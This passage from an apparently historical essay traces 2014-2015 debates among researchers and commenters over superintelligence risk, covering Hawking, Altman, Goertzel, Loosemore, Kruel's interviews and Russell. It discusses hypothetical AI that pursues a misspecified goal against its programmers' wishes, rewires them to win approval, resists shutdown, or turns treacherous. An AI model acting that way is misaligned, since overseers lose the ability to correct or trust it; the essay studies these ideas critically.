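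In another answer, which *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reprints, Schmidhuber described his design for a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is good by the standard of its original goal. Its makers would therefore have one chance, at the start, to set it on the right path. The design addresses the worry that a machine's goal might drift as it improves itself, but not the difficulty of choosing the goal. He expected other people to build rival machines with different goals anyway.

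Schmidhuber's answers don't fit a division of the field into worried outsiders and calm engineers. He was as well qualified as anybody by LeCun's test of error rates, and he thought control would fail. His reasons for staying calm were guesses about what superintelligent machines would find interesting, and had little to do with engineering.

Ng's AMA came last, on 14 April, with his Baidu colleague Adam Coates, soon after his remark about Mars had spread online. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) sorts their answers under eight headings, none of them about risk. In one answer that has some bearing on risk, they explained that engineers used to build knowledge into their programs by hand, but now wrote a learning algorithm, gave it a lot of data and "let the algorithm figure things out". They meant this to encourage beginners, who no longer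 needed years of specialist knowledge. It also means that engineers specify less of what their systems do, which supports Kleinberg and Mullainathan's doubts about how much designers control.

### "The Terminator Conversation"

Hawking also took questions on Reddit. Quartz reported that the site announced his AMA in July 2015 and posted nine written replies on 8 October because he could not easily answer live. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted six of them. The first was to a teacher of AI, machine learning and robotics who said that every class ended up having "The Terminator Conversation".

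The teacher would tell students that the media had exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that the real danger was unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, as with any complicated code that nobody fully understands. The teacher would add that the software had no motives or sentience and was merely "(ruthlessly)" optimising a function that people had written. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk would object, and the class would have an enjoyable argument. The teacher asked whether the two views could be reconciled and whether it was naive to dismiss "evil AI".

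Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but will flood an anthill if there is one in the valley.

Software that ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote is close to the starting point of Bostrom's argument. The teacher and Hawking agreed on almost everything, but differed over when such software goes wrong. The teacher had in mind rare inputs that a programmer forgot, and more testing helps with those. Hawking meant a machine like the coffee robot, which does exactly what its function rewards, so adding unusual cases to the test suite would not fix it.

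Seven months earlier, Schmidhuber had used ants to reassure people. Both comparisons are accurate, because people have not wiped out ants but do flood anthills. The danger depends on whether humans would be in the machines' way. Schmidhuber said the machines would go elsewhere. But they would start out on Earth, using its power stations and factories, alongside people able to switch them off.

A recent AI graduate told Hawking that an existential threat from AI still seemed "very foreign", and asked whether he meant current systems or the distant future. Hawking replied that he meant the future, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to be sure that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetime. A biologist made LeCun's argument that machines have not evolved and so have no urge to compete. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could have any goal, but answered with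 Omohundro's point about instrumental goals.

These explanations are much better than the remark Hawking had made to the BBC ten months earlier about the end of the human race. The nine replies were a selection, though, so the teacher's question may have been included because it gave him such a good chance to explain himself.

### Altman and the start-up world

In early 2015, Sam Altman published two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence. He was running Y Combinator, the start-up investor that owns Hacker News, and would help found OpenAI at the end of the year. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He had planned to write only about what should be done, but after showing drafts to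 a few people, he realized he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called for regulation and gave three reasons why so few people discussed remedies: the problem is very hard, it is probably decades away, and many people are "almost proud" of believing that silicon will never reproduce what their neurons do. The posts were controversial. One objection was that regulation would favor anyone willing to skirt the rules.

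In *Technology predictions*, Altman answered the doubters with a list of failed forecasts, including Rutherford's on atomic energy and a French surgeon's 1839 claim that painless surgery was a chimera. The last entry is "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". This is second-hand evidence that engineers around him were scoffing, and he was annoyed with them. The list also includes a prediction that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014, so it covers excessive optimism about technology as well as excessive doubt.

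### Four replies from the comment threads

Comment threads show which arguments came readily to readers, but not how many engineers held each view, since few commenters mention their jobs. Some commenters were also reacting to a headline. In August, *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (Czapala, 2014) used a Vox article to present Bostrom's argument to a forum for electronics hobbyists, but its title turned his conditional argument into a flat prediction.

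The first 28 of the 517 comments under Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* are a small, non-random sample. Ten belong to a discussion that one sceptical reader started, three mostly thank Alexander, and fifteen belong to a discussion that began with a long comment by another sceptic, Harald K. Of these commenters, only he mentioned doing machine learning at the time, on a large set of music-streaming data, and he said he was no expert.

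Harald K told Alexander to build a machine learning model, because trying to build one "is a very good way to get your feet back on the ground". He admitted he had taken Ng's online course and might be biased towards Ng's views. Alexander replied that he had last used the programming language Matlab in eighth grade.

A data scientist had given similar advice a year earlier on the supercomputing website insideHPC, in answer to Hawking and colleagues, including Russell, whose textbook much of the field had learned from. The data scientist, who used machine learning algorithms every day, called them "simplistic" and "delicate" and wrote that they "require significant human supervision". The writer told the professors to "chill out" and read a good book on statistical learning, and said their worries were "not founded on experience with actually using machine learning".

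Daily work with delicate software is good evidence about that software, but the data scientist went further and called it science fiction to think that stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by many small corrections, would ever become sentient. Six months later, Hinton told Reddit that the success of deep learning lent credibility to the idea that human brains learn by stochastic gradient descent. Jordan thought they did not, and neither man could prove his view. But a model trained by a simple method may not stay simple.

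**AI always overpromises.** Harald K jokingly offered to sell Alexander a Lisp machine, a type of computer built for AI programs. The market for these machines collapsed in the 1980s. Harald K said recent progress had come from simple statistics and a lot of data, while people kept hoping for a revolutionary idea instead. He had watched these methods take programs for the board game Go from weak to strong amateur level in about a decade. His example weakens his case a little, because it shows machines improving a lot without the revolutionary idea.

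One commenter thought AI researchers who believed in superintelligence were no more surprising than astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, since optimists are more likely to enter a field. Alexander answered that people who dismissed researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant would never trust anybody. Another commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. He was right, and if neither group can be trusted, people have to examine the arguments.

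Two commenters drew on ordinary programming. Jaskologist pointed out that a person told to "delete from contacts" would ask whether you really wanted to erase every record, while a database just erases them. He concluded that the nightmare scenarios were about stupid computers that had mysteriously acquired god-like powers. Doctor Mist, who had often seen programs exploit some corner of a problem that he had overlooked, imagined how a program might acquire such powers. In his scenario, he tells his call-screening software in 2019 to put his wife through as fast as possible, and in 2020 he lets it manage his bank account. The software finds that a private fibre-optic line would save a hundredth of a second and that a car salesman keeps tying up the phone, and it has read about poison. Both men knew that software does what it is told and not what people mean, but they disagreed about how much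 people would let it control.

**Some feared people more than AI.** A commenter called Deiseach was less worried about an AI seizing the nuclear launch codes than about somebody giving it the codes and telling it which country to destroy. Another replied that people can already do that without AI. Schmidhuber had also named other humans as the biggest threat. Three scientists who had worked together on neural networks had a similar disagreement in their own AMA. According to Vice's *Even AI Scientists Can't Agree on AI Risks*, a user asked how they would "combat" the fears that Musk and Hawking were stoking. Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming did not want to combat them. He wrote that people would eventually build machines smarter than themselves, and that it was an open question whether the machines would try to take control. Kai Olav Ellefsen agreed with him. Their colleague Jean-Baptiste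 Mouret was "much more frightened by all the autonomy we give to dumb machines", and would prefer a smart machine if one had to decide whether to kill someone. His preference makes sense if the danger is that the machine makes a mistake, but greater intelligence makes a machine with the wrong goal more dangerous.

A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* treated AI as one more technology with safety problems. He wrote that fire burns people too, but nobody stopped using it while waiting for proof that it was friendly. Another reader replied that fire does not get better at what it does.

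The first comment under Alexander's post compared AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had named. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if you refuse. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousand lives, so it seems you should pay, and if you hesitate he can name a larger number. Most people conclude that something is wrong with acting on tiny probabilities of vast losses.

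The objection is strong against Bostrom's calculation about trillions of future digital minds. It is much weaker, as a commenter called Planet replied, if the danger is a few per cent, or even one in a thousand, because people buy insurance against smaller chances than that. Planet cited the researchers on Alexander's list as evidence that the probability was not tiny. The list shows that some experts thought so, but it gives no figure. Another reader asked whether Planet meant AI risk in general or the scenario that MIRI favoured. The distinction is important because doubts about a sudden intelligence explosion do not refute the argument about goals.

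## What the AGI builders answered

Ben Goertzel was trying to build general AI, so he could not say it was too far off to worry about. He was chairman of the AGI company Novamente and had founded the AGI conference series, according to Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. For years before Bostrom's book came out, he and a few other AGI builders had been arguing with MIRI (called the Singularity Institute until 2013) about how a general AI would behave and whether anyone could make it safe before building it.

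### Conferences, OpenCog and people working alone

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe those who pursue general AI directly as a "small minority" of the field. In December 2012 they hosted that year's AGI conference in Oxford, along with a companion meeting on the risks of AGI. The two events drew 111 people, the vast majority of whom did technical work. When Müller and Bostrom polled them soon afterwards, they gave an average chance of 24 per cent that AI able to do most human jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe, three times the average given by the most-cited authors in AI.

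Goertzel's main project was OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI based on code from Novamente. The Singularity Institute and Novamente provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008, and Goertzel took the title of the institute's director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After its leadership changed, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

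Other AGI builders worked in smaller groups or alone. Pei Wang was trying to build general-purpose AI systems and compare them with human intelligence. Richard Loosemore worked at Wells College, a small school in New York State. They argued on mailing lists, in blog comments and at conferences, so their few published essays probably make their opinions look tidier than they were.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

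In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about OpenCog, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute left many of the comments. Several told him they hoped his work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that building an AGI without being 100 per cent sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied at the end of the month with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published.

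He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI carried significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he rejected "highly likely". He had skimmed everything Eliezer Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the claim, so he constructed one from four premises and answered each.

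1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something that has no respect for them. He disagreed, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
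3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff, too fast for people to stop, is fairly likely. He thought this possible but could not estimate the odds. He expected a gradual climb first, during which a machine would very obviously show the intelligence of a highly intelligent human.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will probably end badly. He had no strong sense of the odds here either, and expected experiments on early AGIs to show which features of a design mattered.

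Goertzel was right that these premises do not add up to "highly likely" unless each is close to certain. Suppose a reader grants the first premise and gives each of the other three a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. That is far from near-certain, but still a higher risk than most people would accept. His criticism is therefore strong against the commenters who told him to stop, but much weaker against someone who only wanted more research on safety. He did not oppose such research, and called the ethics of AGI a "Very Important Problem".

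One LessWrong reader thought he had misunderstood the second premise. The reader wrote that the main difficulty was putting roughly human values into a machine, rather than preventing them from drifting later, and that most AGI programmers underestimated how complex those values were. The long history of changing human values does not help with this difficulty, because people held the values at every stage.

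Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the demand for proof. A proof about a computer program applies to a physical machine only if the physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knew how to turn an everyday word like "safety" into a goal precise enough for a proof. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

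Goertzel proposed to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. Engineers normally learn this way, and it is a good answer to anyone who wants a complete theory before anything is built. But Bostrom's treacherous turn, if it is possible, would make the results misleading. Goertzel also weakened his plan later in the essay by writing that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, because if that is true, nobody should count on the pause.

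Finally, he argued that waiting would do harm, because people die every day and advanced AGI could cure diseases and help control other dangerous technologies. He joked that if the commenters could accuse him of a holocaust, he could accuse them of "killing my grandma".

The grandmother argument works only if a year of extra theory would add very little safety. About 55 million people died in 2010, out of some seven billion alive. Even on the very generous assumption that AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 55 million deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of everyone living. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 of a percentage point, even without counting future generations. Goertzel did believe that extra theory would add little safety, because he thought the theorists were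 trying to prove something unprovable, so his case for going ahead rests mostly on his doubts about proof.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014) went further and argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the best-known disaster stories contradict themselves. He wrote the paper for an AAAI symposium held at Stanford that March, about five weeks before The Independent printed Hawking's article. The title comes from a New Yorker piece in which Gary Marcus had imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that puts everyone on an intravenous drip of the brain chemical dopamine. Luke Muehlhauser had similarly written of a superintelligence that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

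Loosemore's argument against such stories goes as follows.

1. The nanny must be extremely intelligent, or people would simply stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. It would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn what it believes, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short.
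3. It concludes that its instruction to make people happy calls for the drip. Its programmers protest that this is plainly not what they meant, and that the plan is exactly the kind of mistake its reasoning is liable to produce.
4. The story continues only if the nanny answers "I don't care". It has to treat its conclusion as beyond question, an assumption that Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
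5. But the nanny knows it is fallible. It cannot know this and also act as if its conclusions were certain, so no coherent superintelligence would behave as the story requires.

Loosemore thought people believed the stories because they pictured only one kind of AI, which he called a "Canonical Logical AI". In such a system, each symbol stands for something definite in the world, and the machine tries to get the highest score on an explicitly written goal, so one badly worded goal can ruin everything. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The system's motives, like its knowledge, would be spread over the whole network. If one element pushed the system towards the drip, thousands of others, to do with consent, dignity and what people usually mean by "happy", would counteract it.

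Loosemore wrote that nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion people already had general intelligence that worked by swarm relaxation. He even expected a badly designed logical AI to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to use swarm relaxation.

His point about designs is good, because arguments about one kind of machine may not apply to another. But people are poor evidence that swarms would be safe, because the seven billion include con artists, who understand very well what their victims want and use that understanding to rob them.

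### Knowing what people meant

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and later covered the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI was supposed to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

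In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible spirit that reads the program and corrects the programmer's mistakes. He argued that no such spirit exists because there is only the program. Even a million training pictures might not rule out the tiny faces if none of the pictures showed one.

A commenter in a discussion titled *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gave Loosemore a more precise version of the same reply. The commenter wrote that an AI could accept that its beliefs might be wrong without treating its goal as something that might be wrong. If its goal were to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded example of happiness, it could know that its makers regretted choosing that goal and still pursue it.

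An invented example shows the difference. The nanny is 99 per cent sure that its programmers would hate the drip. Its measure of brain chemistry gives the drip a score of 100 and an ordinary good life 70. If it picks the plan with the higher score, it picks the drip, and its knowledge of what the programmers want doesn't affect the choice. If it instead picks the plan its programmers are more likely to approve, it picks the good life, which has perhaps a 90 per cent chance of approval, compared with 1 per cent for the drip. The nanny has the same intelligence and knowledge in both cases, but its designers have given it a different rule for choosing.

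Loosemore's argument does not prove that the nanny AI is impossible. It can treat its reasoning as fallible, check it, and find no error, because the dopamine drip does score highest.

Loosemore's partial answer was that designers could include code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, and asked why a machine that has to ask before it acts would rewire the programmers before asking them.

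Loosemore and Yudkowsky were describing different designs. Yudkowsky's machine maximises its programmers' approval, and rewiring them would be a very effective way to get more of it. Loosemore's has to ask before every action, so it could not rewire them without permission, and he was right that this would block Yudkowsky's example. But the designers would still have to make sure that the machine asks honestly, describes its plans fully and counts persuasion as an action, and a very capable machine would have many ways round a carelessly written condition.

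In a later version of the essay on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore described the redesigned AI as "(probably) safer" instead of "safe". In the discussion that followed, he said that readers had missed how much his claims depended on swarm relaxation, and admitted that he had not given enough detail about it in the paper. One of his defenders argued that nobody would naturally build an AI whose goals were kept separate from everything it learned, and compared doing so to fitting a car with a button that makes the wheels fall off, which takes extra work and serves no purpose.

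This is the best form of Loosemore's case, because it turns the dispute to which designs engineers are likely to choose. Replies on that point were less decisive. One reader told Loosemore that the drip and the smiley faces were only illustrations, and that people could guard against any particular failure, but there would be too many for anyone to think of them all in advance. That is a fair reason for caution about every design, including swarms, but it does not show that failures would usually be catastrophic.

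### What Kruel asked the researchers

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed experts to ask what they thought about the risks of AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013. Kruel told the experts that he was not a journalist and had no academic post. He asked when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might then improve itself, how likely it was to cause human extinction, and whether researchers should make it safe before building it. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered, including Wang, Loosemore and Shane Legg. Legg took the danger far more seriously than most.

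The answers give a rough baseline from before the warnings. Kruel reworded his questions between rounds, so the figures below are not strictly comparable.

| Respondent | Even chance of human-level AI | Chance that AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang, AGI builder | 2030 | Would not give a probability |
| J. Storrs Hall, independent AI author | 2030 | "Unlikely but not inconceivable" |
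| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2050, for 80 per cent of human jobs | 0.01 per cent this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2052 | Under 1 per cent |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 100 years | 0.1 per cent |
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | Called the question unanswerable | Zero |

Wang and Hall gave the earliest dates in this group, but neither wanted to wait for a proof of safety. Wang asked what would have happened if people had told the Wright brothers to make the aeroplane provably safe before building it. He thought an AI's experience would shape its behaviour as much as its design did, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. Hall compared the demand for proof to forbidding all births until somebody could show from a baby's DNA that it would never sin. Both comparisons are fair objections to demanding proof. But when an early aeroplane crashed and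 killed the people on board, other engineers could learn from the wreck, while Wang's critics feared that the first AI failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Nilsson's figures are the most puzzling. He estimated a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100, and a 90 per cent chance that it would then make itself superhuman within five years. Together these imply a roughly 80 per cent chance of superintelligence by early next century, yet he put the risk of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. He must have thought that superintelligence would almost certainly be harmless or easy to control, but Kruel did not ask him why.

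Kruel later made a similar complaint about MIRI and Bostrom's institute. In a May 2014 discussion of LeCun's AMA, he wrote that neither ever asked the experts it talked to about its own most controversial beliefs. A researcher who agrees that general AI could be a risk may be thinking of lost jobs, or of five people in a basement starting an AI that takes over the world. Kruel was right that little can be learned from a bare yes. He did ask about one of the disputed claims, the speed of self-improvement, but not about whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off. One reader of the interviews thought that most of the early respondents had never come across Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals.

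Good questions were hard to write. When a reader suggested a hypothetical question about how important it would be to make a dangerous AI safe, Kruel replied that any expert would answer, "How important is your life to you?" Many experts also did not want to take part. The first round included three sets of named answers and eleven anonymous replies, most of which declined. One researcher said the company that had bought his firm did not allow him to answer, and another called speculation about AI a waste of time. The interviews therefore show what some researchers were willing to say under their own names, but they cannot show how common each view was.

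### An old quarrel reaches a larger public

By 2014 many of these people had been arguing with one another for a decade. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of the subject cites a 2002 article by Goertzel on AI morality and a 2006 one on the limits of AI "friendliness". In 2010 Goertzel was criticising the institute that had funded his project two years earlier. Years of disagreement made people less patient. When a reader objected that Yudkowsky had dismissed Loosemore, another replied that Yudkowsky had earned the right to by arguing with Loosemore about AI for years, and added that neither man had built an AI. Loosemore noted sadly that posting his essay had lost him 13 points of "karma", the score that LessWrong readers give one another, in a couple of days, though he found most of the comments constructive.

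Kruel's interviews also caused ill feeling. Someone edited LessWrong's page about them to call the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel answered that he had twice asked the site's readers to improve the questions and had changed them both times. One reader feared that loaded-sounding questions would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later. Kristinn Thórisson's institute in Iceland, IIIM, was more positive. Its *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* presented Thórisson's interview as helping to dispel misconceptions about AI.

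The warnings of 2014 brought this argument to people who had never heard of the Singularity Institute. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and that he was glad only a small group of futurists did. He also named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept it, though a LessWrong reader asked where Bostrom had said so. By 2015 Goertzel was responding to Bostrom's own warnings.

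In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) compared Bostrom's book with Yudkowsky's writings and found that they shared most of their central ideas. He still thought the two had shown that disaster was possible, not that it was likely. His new worry was that Bostrom's book, as he read it, favored heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps restricting its development to a few government-approved researchers. Such limits aren't part of Bostrom's six-step argument, but a reader who accepts the argument might well conclude that fewer people should be allowed to try. For an open-source project like OpenCog, such a rule would be much more serious than hostile blog comments.

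Goertzel proposed working openly instead, so that many people could study early AGIs and learn from them. An open project would have more people to find mistakes and notice its machine going wrong than a secret one would. But in 2010 he had written that he was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff, and those people could use an open-source AGI too.

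## The researchers who took the warnings seriously

Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral dissertation, before he co-founded DeepMind and years before Bostrom's book. Stuart Russell raised the question in his 1994 textbook but began to campaign on it only in 2014. Some students and start-up founders took up the subject after the warnings had made it famous. People who cite researchers' concern about AI often don't distinguish between these cases. The dates matter when judging what the warnings achieved, because statements made in 2014 can't have persuaded anyone who had already made up their mind.

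### Researchers who had decided before 2014

Legg wrote in his dissertation, in a passage reprinted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, that if anything ever approached absolute power, "a superintelligent machine would come close". He thought that careful preparation might avert disaster and also bring unprecedented prosperity. In a later interview he forecast a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI, which he was trying to build himself, in the mid-2020s. He expected the risks to start to matter in practice after that. When Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind required the ethics board and, according to Khatchadourian, also insisted that nobody could ever use its work for espionage or defence.

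David McAllester, whose ideas had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design smarter versions of themselves. A Pittsburgh newspaper quoted him as calling this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He expected people to notice another milestone first, when they could converse easily with computers and automated help systems became helpful. The "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself, would come later. He hoped to experiment on the early, safe systems, and he recommended a blog post by Ben Goertzel, who disagreed with him about how dangerous general AI was but had argued for the same approach to studying it.

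Steve Omohundro worked on machine vision and lip-reading computers before he set up a think tank on safe AI. He concluded from his work on instrumental goals that the field needed "utility engineering", a science of designing goals that lead to the results people want.

Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University thought a technological explosion might happen this century, but he distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Suppose researchers who exist as software need two years to design a computer twice as fast as the one they run on. Once they move to the new machine they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year by the clocks outside, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point their speed would in theory have no limit. But the researchers still experience two years of work for every doubling,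 and none of them has become cleverer. Hutter expected intelligence to rise too if such minds competed for computing power. He also thought the value of an individual life would suddenly drop, "with drastic consequences".

Richard Sutton told the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 that superintelligent machines "will not be under our control". He wanted social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to make the outcome good, and he accepted that ordinary humans would "inevitably" become less important. He distrusted Bostrom's ambition to have researchers solve the control problem before anyone built such a machine, saying that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries."

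The roboticist Hans Moravec, formerly of Carnegie Mellon, went further. He expected machines to match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and he welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. He and Bostrom could in principle have agreed on every prediction and disagreed only about whether the outcome would be bad.

### What Alexander's list can prove

Moravec appears on Scott Alexander's list of May 2015 because its criteria admitted people who expected superintelligence and looked forward to it. Alexander wanted only the most prestigious people in AI, either full professors with highly cited papers or well-respected scientists in industry. Each had to have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk" from superintelligence, so someone who predicted a near-term singularity could qualify without warning of extreme risk.

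Two of the twelve people on the list, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, were dead. Alexander quotes five of the ten living researchers describing a serious danger: Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Murray Shanahan. Moravec was pleased. Hutter, Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrew Davison expected enormous changes and had mixed or unclear feelings about them. Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the idea seriously since 2006. He credited progress in his field and books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found sensational but compelling. He described himself as "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp".

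The ten were also less independent of one another than they look. Legg took his doctorate at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber worked and Hutter had worked. Shanahan and Davison were both at Imperial. So half of the living researchers on the list came from two places, and some may have picked up the idea from colleagues.

Some of Alexander's evidence was thin. He quoted Amazon descriptions for Moravec's views and for a book by Shanahan that had not yet come out. He also undersold his own argument by cutting short Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Good's sentence went on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

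The list still serves its original purpose, which was to refute Popular Science's claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. Russell's name alone was enough to do that. To find out what share of researchers were worried, Alexander would have had to choose people without knowing their opinions and then ask them. He did not claim to have measured this, and he complained that he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers understood the possibility of a sudden takeoff.

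Others were less careful with Alexander's results. Within days, Krakovna (2015) summarised his post for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* and concluded that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". That may have been true, but Alexander had compared believers he had picked himself with sceptics whom journalists had picked, and neither selection can support a claim about AI researchers in general.

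### How Russell came to campaign

For twenty years before the warnings, Russell had been thinking about what would happen if AI succeeded. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his textbook because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success seemed too far away. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

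GiveWell, a charity evaluator, mentions the workshop in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a summary of what he told its staff. The summary is the best evidence of when and why his view changed, because the conversation took place two months before his article with Hawking and about five months before *Superintelligence* appeared. Russell thought the case for putting off work on the risks had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because progress in many parts of AI had sped up and the economic incentives had grown. A marginal improvement to an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to a company. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as with nuclear weapons, and he thought regulators might struggle to keep up. He still believed AI would probably do more good than harm, but with a very wide range of possible outcomes.

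So neither Bostrom's book nor Musk's "demon" remark can have changed Russell's mind, but Bostrom's earlier work may have helped. Russell already sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the notes mention Bostrom's "paperclip argument". No one, except perhaps Russell, can now separate the philosophers' influence from that of the field's progress.

Russell became a public campaigner partly by accident. He later told Ford, in *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview for the book *Architects of Intelligence*, that National Public Radio had called him in Paris, where he was living, to ask about the film *Transcendence*. It wasn't showing there, so he saw it during a stopover in Boston. To his surprise, the film showed Berkeley's computer science department, and he shrank down in his seat as an anti-AI terrorist shot an AI professor played by Johnny Depp.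 The article he then wrote with Hawking and two other physicists was "at least superficially" a review of the film.

Russell's research changed too. *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI should support moments like that one. No programmer could specify what makes such a moment valuable as an objective for a machine, which may be why the experience led him towards machines that start out unsure what people want. The journalist de Quetteville, who also tells the story, writes that Russell realised the whole field had made a "profoundly dangerous mistake". Both accounts date from years later, and people often remember a slow change of mind as a single moment. Russell had already discussed the difficulty of giving a machine an acceptable objective in the GiveWell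 conversation, so the evening on the Metro probably gave him a possible solution to a familiar problem.

By January 2015, Stuart Russell had drafted the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and he was the first to sign it. In an interview with Quanta Magazine that spring, he sounded impressed by how fast AI was moving. DeepMind had built a program that learned within hours to play Atari games better than people, given only the screen and the goal of raising the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said.

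Russell also described what machines still couldn't do. A person performs roughly 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime and cannot plan them one at a time, so people think in larger steps such as "book a flight" or "unlock the door". Nobody knew how a machine could come up with such steps for itself. Russell thought there were two or three problems of this kind, and he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI if researchers solved them all. Ng or Brooks would have given a much longer list. Russell's view was still a guess, because a field can discover new obstacles after clearing the ones it knows about, as LeCun suggested with his image of mountains in the fog.

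Russell described the intelligence explosion when asked what worried him about human-level AI, but said the most convincing argument concerned value misalignment. Many of his critics attacked the explosion argument instead. Russell admitted he did not know whether machines would need better and better values as they became more intelligent, or whether a system that behaved well would continue to.

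A few weeks later Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge. Krakovna (2015) reports in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* that he covered value alignment and ways of containing a machine, and corrected common misconceptions about the risks. According to the abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he would argue that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". Fifteen months before the lecture, he had suggested to GiveWell that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two.

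### What his colleagues said in private

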